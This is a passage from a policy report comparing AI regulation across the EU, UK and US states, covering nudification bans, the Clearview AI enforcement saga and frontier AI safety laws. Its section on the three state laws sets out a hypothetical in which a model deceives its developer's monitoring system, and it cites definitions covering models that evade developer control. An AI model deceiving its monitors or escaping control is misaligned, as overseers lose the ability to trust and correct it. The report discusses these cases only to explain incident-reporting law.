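Some developers of open-weight models instead use their licences to exclude certain territories. Meta's terms for Llama 4, a family of models released in 2025 that handle text and images, grant no rights to individuals who live in the European Union or companies based there. They may still use products that others have built with the models. Tencent's licence for its HunyuanVideo model excludes the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea, and forbids using the model's output there.

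A licence only grants permission, so excluding a territory does not by itself stop anybody there from downloading or running the model. The developer would have to discover the breach and sue. A European company with a legal department will probably comply, but somebody who wants to make fake nudes of a colleague is already willing to break a more serious rule than a licence term. Territorial exclusions mainly help the developer argue that it did not supply the model in a territory whose law it wanted to avoid. They do very little to prevent abuse, and they can deprive law-abiding users of a useful model.

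### Copies already downloaded

The responses differ in whom they affect, but none of them retrieves a file.

| Response | Who loses access | Copies already downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Civitai's block on the UK | British visitors, to lawful and unlawful models alike | Still work |
| Civitai's ban on models of real people | Users everywhere | Still work, and users can post them elsewhere |
| Hugging Face's new terms | Users everywhere, once the site acts on a breach | Still work |
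| Territorial licence exclusion | People in the territory who respect the licence | Still work, but without permission |
| Withdrawal of a hosted nudification service | Users in Australia | Customers never had the model, but keep their pictures |

Only the last response leaves former users without a working tool. After the others, what happens to downloaded copies depends on criminal law. Once the UK's ban on possession starts, it will cover downloaded child abuse image-generators but not nudification adapters. The Oxford study counted 14.9 million downloads from before Civitai's ban, but could not determine how many people had made them or where those people lived.

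## The European Union: common rules enforced country by country

On 2 December 2026 the European Union began to apply a single ban on AI systems that make fake intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The ban has the same wording in all 27 member states, so a distributor gains nothing by looking for the country with the most convenient definition. But the member states do much of the enforcing, and many were late to appoint anyone to do it.

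*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added the ban to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. An EU regulation applies in every member state without a national law to copy it, while a directive sets goals that each state must meet through its own law. The EU has used a regulation against the tools and a directive, Directive (EU) 2024/1385, against people who publish the images.

### What the ban says

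The first half of the ban prohibits "the placing on the market, the putting into service or the use" of AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, videos, audio or similar material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing that person "engaged in sexually explicit activities". It does not apply if the person's consent is "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit". The second half does the same for child sexual abuse material, as a 2011 directive defines it, "except where a 'without right' defence applies under national law".

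A supplier breaks the ban only in two cases. The first is when the system's "intended purpose" is to make such material. The second is when the system has a different purpose but lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards" to prevent the forbidden output reliably and to correct misuse. This second case applies only if the output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can get "without requiring significant technical modification".

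The second test matters most for a general image editor with a filter that often fails. Such an editor would probably fall outside the English offence, while Minnesota's law would penalise every failure. Under the EU ban, the company's liability depends on how good its precautions were. Under the regulation's preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or make it sufficiently unlikely. Because the state of the art advances, a filter that was adequate in 2026 may not be in 2028.

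Users break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material. The preamble also excludes cartoonish depictions, medical images and clothes "try-on" applications that expose no intimate parts. A service that makes nude images of consenting adults can stay on the market, but it needs a reliable way to collect and prove their consent.

The exception for child abuse material depends on national law. The "without right" defence protects people such as police investigators and safety testers, but each member state's criminal law determines who qualifies. A company could therefore test its model lawfully in one country and risk prosecution for the same test in another. Britain's planned testing defence should avoid this problem within the UK.

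### Adapters, hobbyists and people at home

Michael McNamara, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the ban, said that it was stopping the abuse "at source" (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). That description is fair for a commercial app but less accurate for models that people share as files.

The ban applies to AI systems, and the AI Act's original preamble says that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. An adapter is even less complete, so a nudification adapter on a file-sharing site may fall outside the ban until somebody builds it into a working program. The British bans avoid this difficulty because they cover "things".

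Hobbyists could also argue that they are not supplying the market, because the Act defines supply to the market as supply "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not the product is free. The uploaders in the Oxford study had earned very little, so a regulator might struggle to show that their activity was commercial.

The Act calls a user with legal duties a "deployer", and its definition excludes anyone using a system in "a personal non-professional activity". A man who makes a fake nude of a colleague on his own laptop and shows it to nobody therefore seems to be outside the ban on use, and only national criminal law can deal with him.

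Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, found another gap when they searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members to deepfake pornography. Of these, 46 were women, about one in six of the women in the Parliament. Not all 50 were necessarily pictured, because some search results were leftovers from pages that may never have held an image. Eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online. Another 22 members had pages on "gateway" sites, which place links to nudification tools beside a person's portrait or biography. The ban does not clearly cover these sites because they do not supply or run an AI system. Shultz and colleagues want the EU to extend the rules to gateway sites and to the misuse of open-weight models.

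### Large fines for large companies

The maximum fine for breaking the ban is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's 2 December announcement, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The higher figure applies to large companies, while under the AI Act the lower one applies to small and medium-sized companies.

This makes a big difference for specialist nudification services, many of which are probably small. A service with a turnover of €2 million would face a maximum fine of €140,000. Minnesota's law, if the courts uphold it, allows a penalty of up to $500,000 for a single unlawful use. The July amendments gave somewhat larger companies, known as small mid-caps, a similar reduction in other fines under the Act, but not in fines for prohibited practices.

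An order to take the product off the market may therefore threaten a small service more than the fine does. People can also complain to the authorities or rely on the ban directly in court.

### Who enforces the ban

The regulation divides enforcement between national market surveillance authorities, which check that products comply with EU law, and the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. With some exceptions, the AI Office alone supervises the provider when the same company or group of companies develops both a general-purpose model and the system built on it. It also supervises AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Grok on the social network X appears to meet both conditions. National authorities supervise an independent developer's app built on somebody else's open-weight model.

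Member states had to appoint market surveillance authorities under the AI Act by 2 August 2025. In spring 2026, the European Commission's official list, *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, still named a national contact point for only eight of the 27 states, and three of those appointments were awaiting final adoption. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) also counted eight in March.

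A tracker run by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, was more up to date and covered more than the contact points. On 17 June 2026, it showed that nine states had named both kinds of authority the Act requires, the market surveillance authority and the one that approves outside inspectors. Twelve had made some progress, such as publishing a draft law. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had named neither. Germany and France, the EU's two largest economies, were among the twelve and still working on their laws less than six months before the ban began. Some states have probably caught up since then.

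The law firm CMS was much more positive in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, which counted about 2,000 authorities and concluded that every state had met its obligation. But that total includes bodies that inspect particular kinds of product, such as Greece's recycling agency. An official who can check the AI in a machine does not necessarily have the power or skills to investigate a nudification app.

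Funding and staffing an authority is also harder than naming one. The AI Act requires states to provide enough money and technical staff, but no published figures show how many people any national authority has assigned to this ban. The EU unit that evaluates AI models had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Those staff also have to examine the most advanced general-purpose models.

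A state that is ready can partly make up for one that is not. If an authority finds a banned system and the supplier does not fix the problem across the EU, the authority can remove the system from its own market and notify the other states' authorities. They have 30 days to object in cases under this ban. If nobody objects, every other state must restrict the system too. If somebody does, the Commission has 60 days to decide whether the measure was justified. CMS expects this procedure to settle most conflicts, but expects different interpretations to coexist for the first few years. Schrepel (2026), in *One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations*, mapped national AI laws and bills since 2021 and concluded that enforcement now tests the single market more than national rules do.

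The Commission published draft guidelines on the ban the day it took effect and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027. National authorities therefore have to begin enforcing it without final guidance on what counts as an adequate safeguard.

### A minimum standard for criminal law

Directive 2024/1385, on violence against women and domestic violence, sets a minimum standard for output offences. By 14 June 2027, member states must make it a crime to publish real intimate images of a person without consent, if this is likely to cause the person serious harm. They must also criminalise producing or altering material that makes someone appear to be "engaged in sexually explicit activities" and then publishing it, on the same conditions. Threatening to do either to coerce someone must be a crime as well. The maximum sentence must be at least one year in prison.

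The provision on fakes is narrow in two ways. It requires publication, so it does not oblige states to punish someone who makes an image and keeps it. It also mentions only sexual activity, while the provision on real images mentions intimate parts as well. It therefore does not clearly cover a fake picture of a woman who is naked but not doing anything sexual, which is what many nudification tools produce. States may go further, and will need to if they want to protect people properly.

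The directive is stronger on jurisdiction. Each member state must claim jurisdiction over its own nationals and over offences committed even partly on its territory. This must include online offences committed using services accessed from its territory, wherever the provider is based, so a state can't excuse inaction merely because the website is American.

The AI Act and the directive may leave a gap for private users. Suppose a student downloads an adapter, makes a fake nude of a classmate and keeps it to himself. The AI Act's ban on use does not apply to personal activity, and the directive does not require his country to punish him unless he publishes the picture. If his country has enacted only the minimum the directive requires, he may have committed no crime under these rules, although national privacy or harassment laws might apply.

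### The Netherlands, Ireland and Denmark

The Netherlands goes further than the directive. Its criminal code makes it an offence to intentionally and unlawfully make a sexual image of a person, even if the maker never shares it. In November 2023 an Amsterdam court applied an earlier version of this offence to a man who had made a deepfake pornographic video of a television presenter. Dutch law covers the student, but the country was slower to set up enforcement of the AI Act. In June the Future of Life Institute found that it had only a draft law, which would divide enforcement among ten authorities.

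Ireland had its authorities ready much earlier. It designated 15 existing bodies in 2025 and planned a National AI Office to coordinate them by August 2026. Its main law on intimate images, from 2020, covers images of what "purports to be" a person's intimate parts, which is broad enough to include fakes. Someone who distributes such an image intending harm, or reckless about causing it, can go to prison for seven years. But the law's offences are recording, distributing, publishing and threatening, and privately generating a fake is not clearly any of these.

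Denmark is the only member state the directive does not bind, because it has a long-standing opt-out from EU criminal law measures of this kind. It can pass the same offences voluntarily, and in 2025 its government proposed a different approach, a change to copyright law that would give people rights over realistic digital imitations of themselves.

Denmark was among the first countries to name its AI Act authorities, in a law that took effect in August 2025. That law dealt with prohibited practices, and a later bill dealt with other duties. The following August, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that nobody in Denmark was yet supervising the Act's rules on labelling AI content, because the bill had lapsed when an election was called. A Dane who found an unlabelled deepfake that month had no proper way to complain about the missing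 label.

| | Netherlands | Ireland | Denmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act authorities in June 2026 | Draft law naming ten | 15 existing bodies designated | Digital government agency, with two others |
| Bound by Directive 2024/1385 | Yes | Yes, by its own choice | No |
| Making a fake sexual image and keeping it | Crime | Not clearly covered by the 2020 law | Outside any EU minimum |

These differences do little to help the maker of a commercial app, because the AI Act's ban applies in all three countries. They matter more to users, but mainly to those who already live under the weaker law, as in Australia. There is no evidence that anyone has moved to take advantage of it.

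### Data protection: one text and many enforcers

The EU has been enforcing one text through many authorities for longer in data protection than in AI. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, limits what organisations may do with personal information and allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

A company that operates in several member states normally deals with one lead authority, in the country of its main European establishment. For Meta, Google and TikTok that is Ireland. The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If the lead authority rejects their objections, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board, where all the national authorities sit. The Board decides by a two-thirds majority, or by a simple majority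 if it can't reach two-thirds in time, and its decision binds the lead authority.

This arrangement spares companies 27 investigations into the same conduct. It also means the handling of a complaint from Vienna can depend on how quickly and strictly officials in Dublin work. The Austrian campaign group noyb complained about Facebook and Instagram on the GDPR's first day, and the Irish authority announced its final decisions in January 2023, more than four and a half years later.

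Open disputes have been rare, but some have led to much larger fines. Lead authorities had issued about 1,500 draft decisions by November 2023, according to the Commission's 2024 review of the GDPR. The Board had settled nine disputes under the ordinary procedure by the end of 2023, eight of them over Irish drafts. Ireland proposed to fine WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million, and after the Board intervened the fine was €225 million. The Irish draft on Meta's transfers of data to the United States contained no fine, but the final decision, in May 2023, imposed one of €1.2 billion.

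The authorities were applying the same articles to the same facts, so common wording was not enough to produce common results. The Board brought the results closer together but added delay. Even then, imposing a fine does not guarantee payment, because companies can appeal and the Irish authority cannot collect a fine until a court confirms it.

After seven years of experience, the EU evidently concluded that identical rights also needed more uniform procedures. In 2025 it adopted a further regulation on procedure in cross-border cases, which will apply from April 2027. The regulation standardises what a complaint must contain and requires the lead authority to share its view of the main issues early, before positions become fixed. The lead authority will normally have 15 months to produce a draft decision, with up to 12 more for complex cases. Under a simplified procedure, it will have 12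 months in total.

The AI Act uses only part of this system. The AI Office resembles a lead authority for the companies it supervises, but as an EU body it does not depend on one member state's budget or politics. For everyone else there is no lead authority, so any national regulator can start a case. This avoids the bottleneck in Dublin, but each authority can also wait for another to act.

### Clearview AI

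Clearview AI is a New York company that has built a searchable database of faces from billions of photographs it collected from the internet without asking the people in them. A police officer can upload a picture of a stranger and find other pictures of the same person, with links to where they appeared.

Clearview has no establishment in the EU, so the lead-authority system does not apply to it, and each national authority can act separately. In May 2021 a group of privacy organisations complained to the authorities in Austria, France, Greece, Italy and the United Kingdom. The UK had left the EU but kept the GDPR's text in its own law. The Netherlands later investigated as well. The case is therefore a good test of how much a shared legal text can achieve when no single authority enforces it.

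| Country | Decision | Fine | Known payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | February 2022 | €20 million | None |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.55 million | None; Clearview appealed |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | None |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million | None |
| France | April 2023 | €5.2 million for ignoring the first decision | None |
| Austria | May 2023 | No fine | – |
| Netherlands | May 2024, announced in September | €30.5 million | None |

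The EU fines add up to €95.7 million. The Dutch authority also threatened further penalties of up to €5.1 million if the violations continued. All six authorities concluded in separate investigations that Clearview had broken the law, but they responded differently. Austria ordered the company to delete the complainant's data and appoint a European representative, but did not fine it. The British regulator first proposed a penalty of just over £17 million, then more than halved it.

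Clearview called the Dutch fine unlawful and "unenforceable", and said it had no place of business or customers in the EU. The Dutch authority pointed out that the company had not objected in time and so could no longer appeal.

### The British rulings on jurisdiction

Clearview did appeal in Britain, and in October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against the regulator, ruled in its favour. The tribunal accepted that the law could apply to a foreign company that monitored the behaviour of people in Britain, and that Clearview's service was related to such monitoring by its clients. But by then those clients were all foreign police and security bodies or their contractors. The tribunal held that the law did not cover the activities of foreign governments, and therefore did not cover Clearview's processing either.

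The Upper Tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025. It held that a private company does not share a foreign state's protection merely because it sells to that state. It also interpreted monitoring broadly, saying it can include automatically collecting and sorting information that lets someone else watch a person later. The regulator therefore had jurisdiction, and the Upper Tribunal sent the case back to the First-tier Tribunal to decide the rest of the appeal.

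The ruling helps regulators of AI services, because many foreign suppliers could make an argument like Clearview's about their customers. But arguments about a regulator's reach can take years to resolve. More than three years after the fine, British judges had settled only that the regulator was entitled to consider the case.

### Trying to collect

European authorities have tried to put more pressure on Clearview. France added its €5.2 million penalty because the company had not shown that it had complied with the first decision, but a company that ignored the first fine could ignore this one too. The Dutch authority said it would examine whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally liable. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers. A criminal case could restrict the managers' travel to Europe, which a fine against the company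 does not do. There is no public report of any payment resulting from these steps.

European authorities have difficulty collecting fines from Clearview because it keeps its money and computers in the United States. Minnesota would have the same difficulty with a foreign nudification service. More precise wording in the GDPR would not change this. The new deadlines for cross-border cases will not change it either, because they speed up a lead-authority procedure that never applied to Clearview.

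The fines and orders helped close the European market. Clearview says it has no customers in the EU, and authorities can punish European organisations that use it. In 2021, Sweden's regulator fined the country's police for using it. But photos of Europeans are still useful to Clearview's customers elsewhere, so losing the European market did not force the company to delete them.

American plaintiffs have obtained more from Clearview. In 2022 it settled a case under an Illinois law on biometric data by agreeing to stop selling its database to most private businesses across the United States. In 2025 a federal judge approved a class action settlement that gave class members a 23% stake in the company, worth an estimated $52 million. Illinois law covers far fewer people than the GDPR, but American courts had jurisdiction over Clearview.

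### A nudification service outside Europe

Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the AI Act applies to providers who put systems on the EU market "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union". A nudification service in a country that ignores European penalties could respond as Clearview did. It might be harder to pursue than Clearview, which has a known address and named managers.

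Unlike Clearview, which can use European photographs without having European customers, a nudification service earns money in Europe only if Europeans can find it, install it and pay for it. This makes it more vulnerable to enforcement, because the companies that connect it to customers are often large firms with European offices and assets. On the day the ban took effect, the European Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they were keeping nudification apps off their services. It used the Digital Services Act, a separate EU law under which the Commission itself supervises the largest platforms, so it did not have to wait for national authorities to be ready.

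These requests are only questions so far, and people can also reach a tool without using these platforms. Shultz and colleagues found that most of the harm occurs on small, often offshore sites, while the EU's strongest duties apply to the largest platforms. They recommend that search engines remove every result for a domain once authorities have seized it, and that payment providers, hosts and domain registrars be required to check whom they serve.

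## Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois regulate the companies that train the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. Their laws require developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents to the state and, in Illinois, hire an outside auditor, but they do not ban any model. The laws address disasters, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

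California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. The three laws are so similar that a large developer would gain almost nothing by choosing one state over another. Most or all of the duties do not apply to small companies or to people who modify someone else's model, and this is equally true in all three states.

### Who counts as a frontier developer

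The three laws share their main definitions, which appear in *California SB 53* (2025), AGORA's archived copy of the California Act, and in the texts of the other two laws. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A frontier developer is a person or company that trains one. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

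The definition of catastrophic risk is also the same. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

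The computing power used to train a model is an imperfect guide to how dangerous it is, since a developer with better methods could train an equally dangerous model with fewer operations. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may also pose catastrophic risks and require more legislation.

### Duties and penalties

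Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they assess catastrophic risks, protect unreleased weights and decide whether to release a model. They also send the state summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from using their models internally.

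| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but framework and audit from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years | Every year |
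| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Whistleblower protections in the Act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The biggest difference among the three states' laws is the audit required by the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The auditor must have access to unredacted documents and no financial interest in the developer. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's rules on frameworks and disclosure, not whether its models are safe, so a developer that promised little in its framework could pass.

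### One incident and three deadlines

Suppose a large developer in San Francisco, with customers in all three states, is using a new model internally. At 9am on Monday 1 February 2027, its engineers find logs that give them a reasonable belief that the model has been deceiving the company's monitoring system outside testing, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. They confirm this at 9am on Friday. Nobody has been hurt, but all three laws still treat this kind of deception as a critical safety incident.

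In Illinois the reporting period starts when the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief, so the report is due by 9am on Thursday 4 February. The New York State Assembly (2026) bill that gave the RAISE Act its final form is less clear, because it allows 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred "or" from learning facts that support a reasonable belief. A cautious company would report by Thursday, though it might argue that it had until the following Monday. California allows 15 days from "discovering" the incident, so the report is due on 16 February if the company discovered it on Monday and on 20 February if it did so on Friday.

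The company can meet every deadline if it reports to all three states by Thursday morning. It can use nearly the same document for each, because each state's form requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether internal use was involved. If the engineers had discovered an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three laws would have required them to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

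The company could still wait until 16 February to report the incident to California, but by then New York would have had the report for 12 days, and its officials may pass reports to other governments. The different deadlines therefore create some extra work but don't allow the company to keep the incident secret.

### Avoiding one state's law

New York's law applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state". Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, so a company with no office in New York is probably still subject to the law if New Yorkers can use its model. It could avoid the law by geoblocking the state and keeping its staff and computers out, but it would lose a large market, and California would still require the same framework and incident reports.

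California's Act has no such clause, and Illinois's law mentions a link to the state only in its registration rule. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that New York's narrower wording may help its law survive legal challenges. Courts would have to decide how far the other two laws can reach within the constitutional limits that also affect Minnesota's nudification law.

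The most plausible gap between the states is in protection for employees who report dangers. A developer could base its safety team in New York, where the RAISE Act does not protect these employees, though the state's general whistleblower law might. California's protections might also cover some of them if their employer is Californian. There is no evidence that a developer has moved staff to discourage complaints, and doing so would be expensive.

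California's SB 53 already requires an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates for the employee and quarterly reports to directors, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says that Illinois goes beyond California by requiring these. California's law is stronger in some respects. Once an employee shows that whistleblowing was a contributing factor in the alleged retaliation, the employer must prove its case by clear and convincing evidence.

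### A small company that modifies an open-weight model

Suppose a company with $4 million in annual revenue downloads an open-weight model that a large developer trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The small company uses another 10²² operations to adapt the model for chemistry and publishes the new weights.

The modified model is probably still a frontier model, because the definition includes the computing power used for the original training run as well as for later changes. But the company is probably not a frontier developer, which California and New York define as someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold. The company has used one ten-thousandth of that amount.

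An attorney general could argue that the original run counts towards the company's total, whoever paid for it. The argument is slightly stronger in Illinois, where the definition leaves out the words about what the person has used. Even if the argument succeeded, the company would be too small to be a large developer and would have only the basic duties, which the California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 describes as a high-level transparency report and incident reporting, along with the rules on false statements and whistleblowers.

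| | Original large developer | Small company, on the likely reading | Small company, if the original training counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework and Illinois audit | Yes | No | No |
| Transparency report | Yes | No | Yes |
| Incident reports | Yes, for its own models | No | Yes |
| Civil penalty for failing to report | Yes | No | No |

The legal argument matters much less given the last row, which shows that all three laws reserve their main civil penalties for large frontier developers. An attorney general therefore could not use those penalties to punish the small company for not reporting an incident.

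The original developer might have to report a disaster to which its model materially contributed. But because it does not run the modified copy, it may never learn of the disaster, and the reporting period would then never start.

No state covers this activity, so the problem does not come from differences between state laws. The small company has no reason to move from California to Illinois, and the company's position would not change if a fourth state copied the same text. A legislature would have to write a new duty to cover the activity.

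Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) contrasts SB 53 with SB 1047, an earlier California bill that covered modified versions of models and their misuse by others. The governor vetoed SB 1047. Research by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that legislators in several states turned away from liability and towards transparency, partly because of the controversy over that bill.

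There is a reasonable case for not regulating those who modify AI models, since most of them do harmless work and many could not afford a compliance department. But without such regulation, a developer's published safety plan may describe safeguards that are missing from the modified copy people use.

### How the states copied one another

The similarity between the laws is deliberate. Governor Gavin Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states when he signed it in September 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York's legislature had already passed a different bill in June. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing that bill on 19 December, and signed the amendment containing the changes on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

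The amendment replaced New York's computing-based test for a large developer with California's $500 million revenue test. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, it also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one. The drafters also copied California's preamble. Both preambles describe their state as "leading the world in artificial intelligence innovation and research" and list wildfire forecasting among the benefits of AI.

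According to DLA Piper (2026), Illinois legislators then chose between the California and New York laws on the few points where they still differed. The Illinois law has New York's 72-hour deadline and registration system, California's whistleblower protections and a new audit requirement. A new law in Virginia only requires officials to study whether a system of independent auditors would work.

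Copying between states has made their laws fairly consistent without a federal law, especially in the definitions that determine who has to comply. A developer operating in all three states must meet the strictest version of each rule, so the later laws have raised standards for those developers. But New York lowered its penalties to match California's, which shows that pursuing consistency for its own sake can also weaken a law.

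The states don't have to keep their laws consistent. New York's office can make its own rules and consider further reporting requirements. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions. If California changed its computing threshold and the other states did not, a company could count as a frontier developer in one state but not in another.

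### What compliance costs

The industry mainly complains that each new state law adds filings, fees and legal advice without necessarily making anyone safer. Companies also cannot easily predict what the next legislature will require. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that supporters of national rules in Congress make a similar argument about avoiding a "patchwork" of state laws.

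A large developer that files quarterly summaries in all three states will send 12 a year, most of them presumably almost identical. It must register in New York and Illinois and pay a share of what each state spends on administering its law. From 2028 it must also pay for the Illinois audit.

Supporters of SB 53 replied that the companies it covers spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training, according to the California Legislature's bill analysis. According to the Act's findings, the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. Under all three laws, a company can include its transparency report in a longer document it would publish anyway. Governor JB Pritzker argued that states had to act because Congress and the president had been unwilling to, according to the Daily Herald's account of the Illinois signing.

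The states have the better argument for companies this large, but it doesn't justify sending the same summary to three offices. The industry is also divided over the laws. OpenAI supported the Illinois bill while a trade group opposed it, as da Costa reports in *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*.

These costs also give companies little reason to evade the laws, since leaving three large markets would cost far more than complying. The laws' small penalties are a greater weakness. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. New York's specific penalty for failing to register is $1,000 a day ($365,000 a year) plus the unpaid fees. A company that wanted to keep something secret might find it cheaper to break the law than to leave those markets.

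### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress can preempt state laws, meaning it can replace them with a national one. In 2025 Republicans tried to impose a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* describes how a Senate committee rewrote the proposal to require states seeking certain federal broadband funds to comply with the moratorium. That July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal from the bill that contained it.

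President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. In it, he directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws it considered too burdensome. He also used broadband funding as leverage again and asked officials to draft a national law that would override conflicting state laws. The order could not repeal a state law by itself, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

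The Justice Department has since supported xAI's challenge to Minnesota's nudification ban, but no court appears to have blocked any of the three frontier laws.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft proposed preempting state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the preemption could cover all three states' frontier AI laws.

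The draft's rules differed in part from the states' rules. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft's definition of a critical safety incident was broader than the state definitions in one way, because it did not require actual harm. But the definition left out models that deceive their developers, so the hypothetical San Francisco company might have had nothing to report. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its preemption of state laws would make it do more harm than good.

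Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. The Foundation for American Innovation, which favoured it, said the bill would take precedence over new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, but would generally leave states free to regulate how people deploy and use AI. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

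### The bills pending in December 2026

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, which she outlined on 19 November, would instead set a federal floor, a form of minimum harmonisation. Two more proposals followed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported on 4 December that none of the three would preempt stronger state laws, and called this a "remarkable shift".

All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how much control they would give it:

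- The revised FRONTIER Act would rely on independent organisations to evaluate models and would set no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also use independent evaluators, but a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. It would also let officials limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities.

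The SAFE AI Act is the only one of these bills with a Republican backer, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. State laws will therefore remain the main legislation on frontier safety for some time, even if Congress acts quickly. The White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. If they comply, much of the work for the Illinois audit may be under way before that requirement takes effect in 2028.

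All three state laws provide for federal standards to satisfy some of their requirements. California and New York may let developers meet their incident-reporting rules by following an equivalent federal standard, though developers would still have to send New York copies of the reports. Illinois must designate suitable federal standards, but only if they also require equivalent outside audits. The revised FRONTIER Act could therefore reduce duplicate work without overriding any state law, if its requirements were strict enough to qualify.

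California may soon go well beyond reporting requirements. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a November report, commissioned by Governor Newsom, that calls for the state to have the power to issue emergency shutdown orders and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI autonomously trains a more powerful successor. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said that he will start working with the legislature on the recommendations in January.

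State borders would matter much more under a law that capped AI research than under one that required reporting. A developer that serves Californians cannot avoid a reporting duty by moving its computers to Nevada. But if California capped only the research done inside the state, the developer could do that research in Nevada and sell the resulting model in California. The legislature could prevent this by applying the cap to every developer that sells in California, although the law would then regulate work in other states and would probably be harder to defend in court.

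## Age-verification laws in American states: measured changes in user behaviour

Most AI restrictions are too new for anyone to have measured how users respond to them, but researchers have measured how people responded to American age-verification laws for pornography websites. Since January 2023, half the states have started requiring these sites to check that visitors are adults. People continued most of their viewing by using sites that ignored the laws or by hiding which state they were in.

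### A natural experiment

Louisiana's age-verification law, the first of its kind, took effect on 1 January 2023. It requires websites where more than a third of the material is pornographic to check visitors' ages using government identification or a commercial service. By January 2026, 25 states had such laws in force, according to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026). The Supreme Court upheld the Texas law 6–3 in June 2025, so the laws will probably last.

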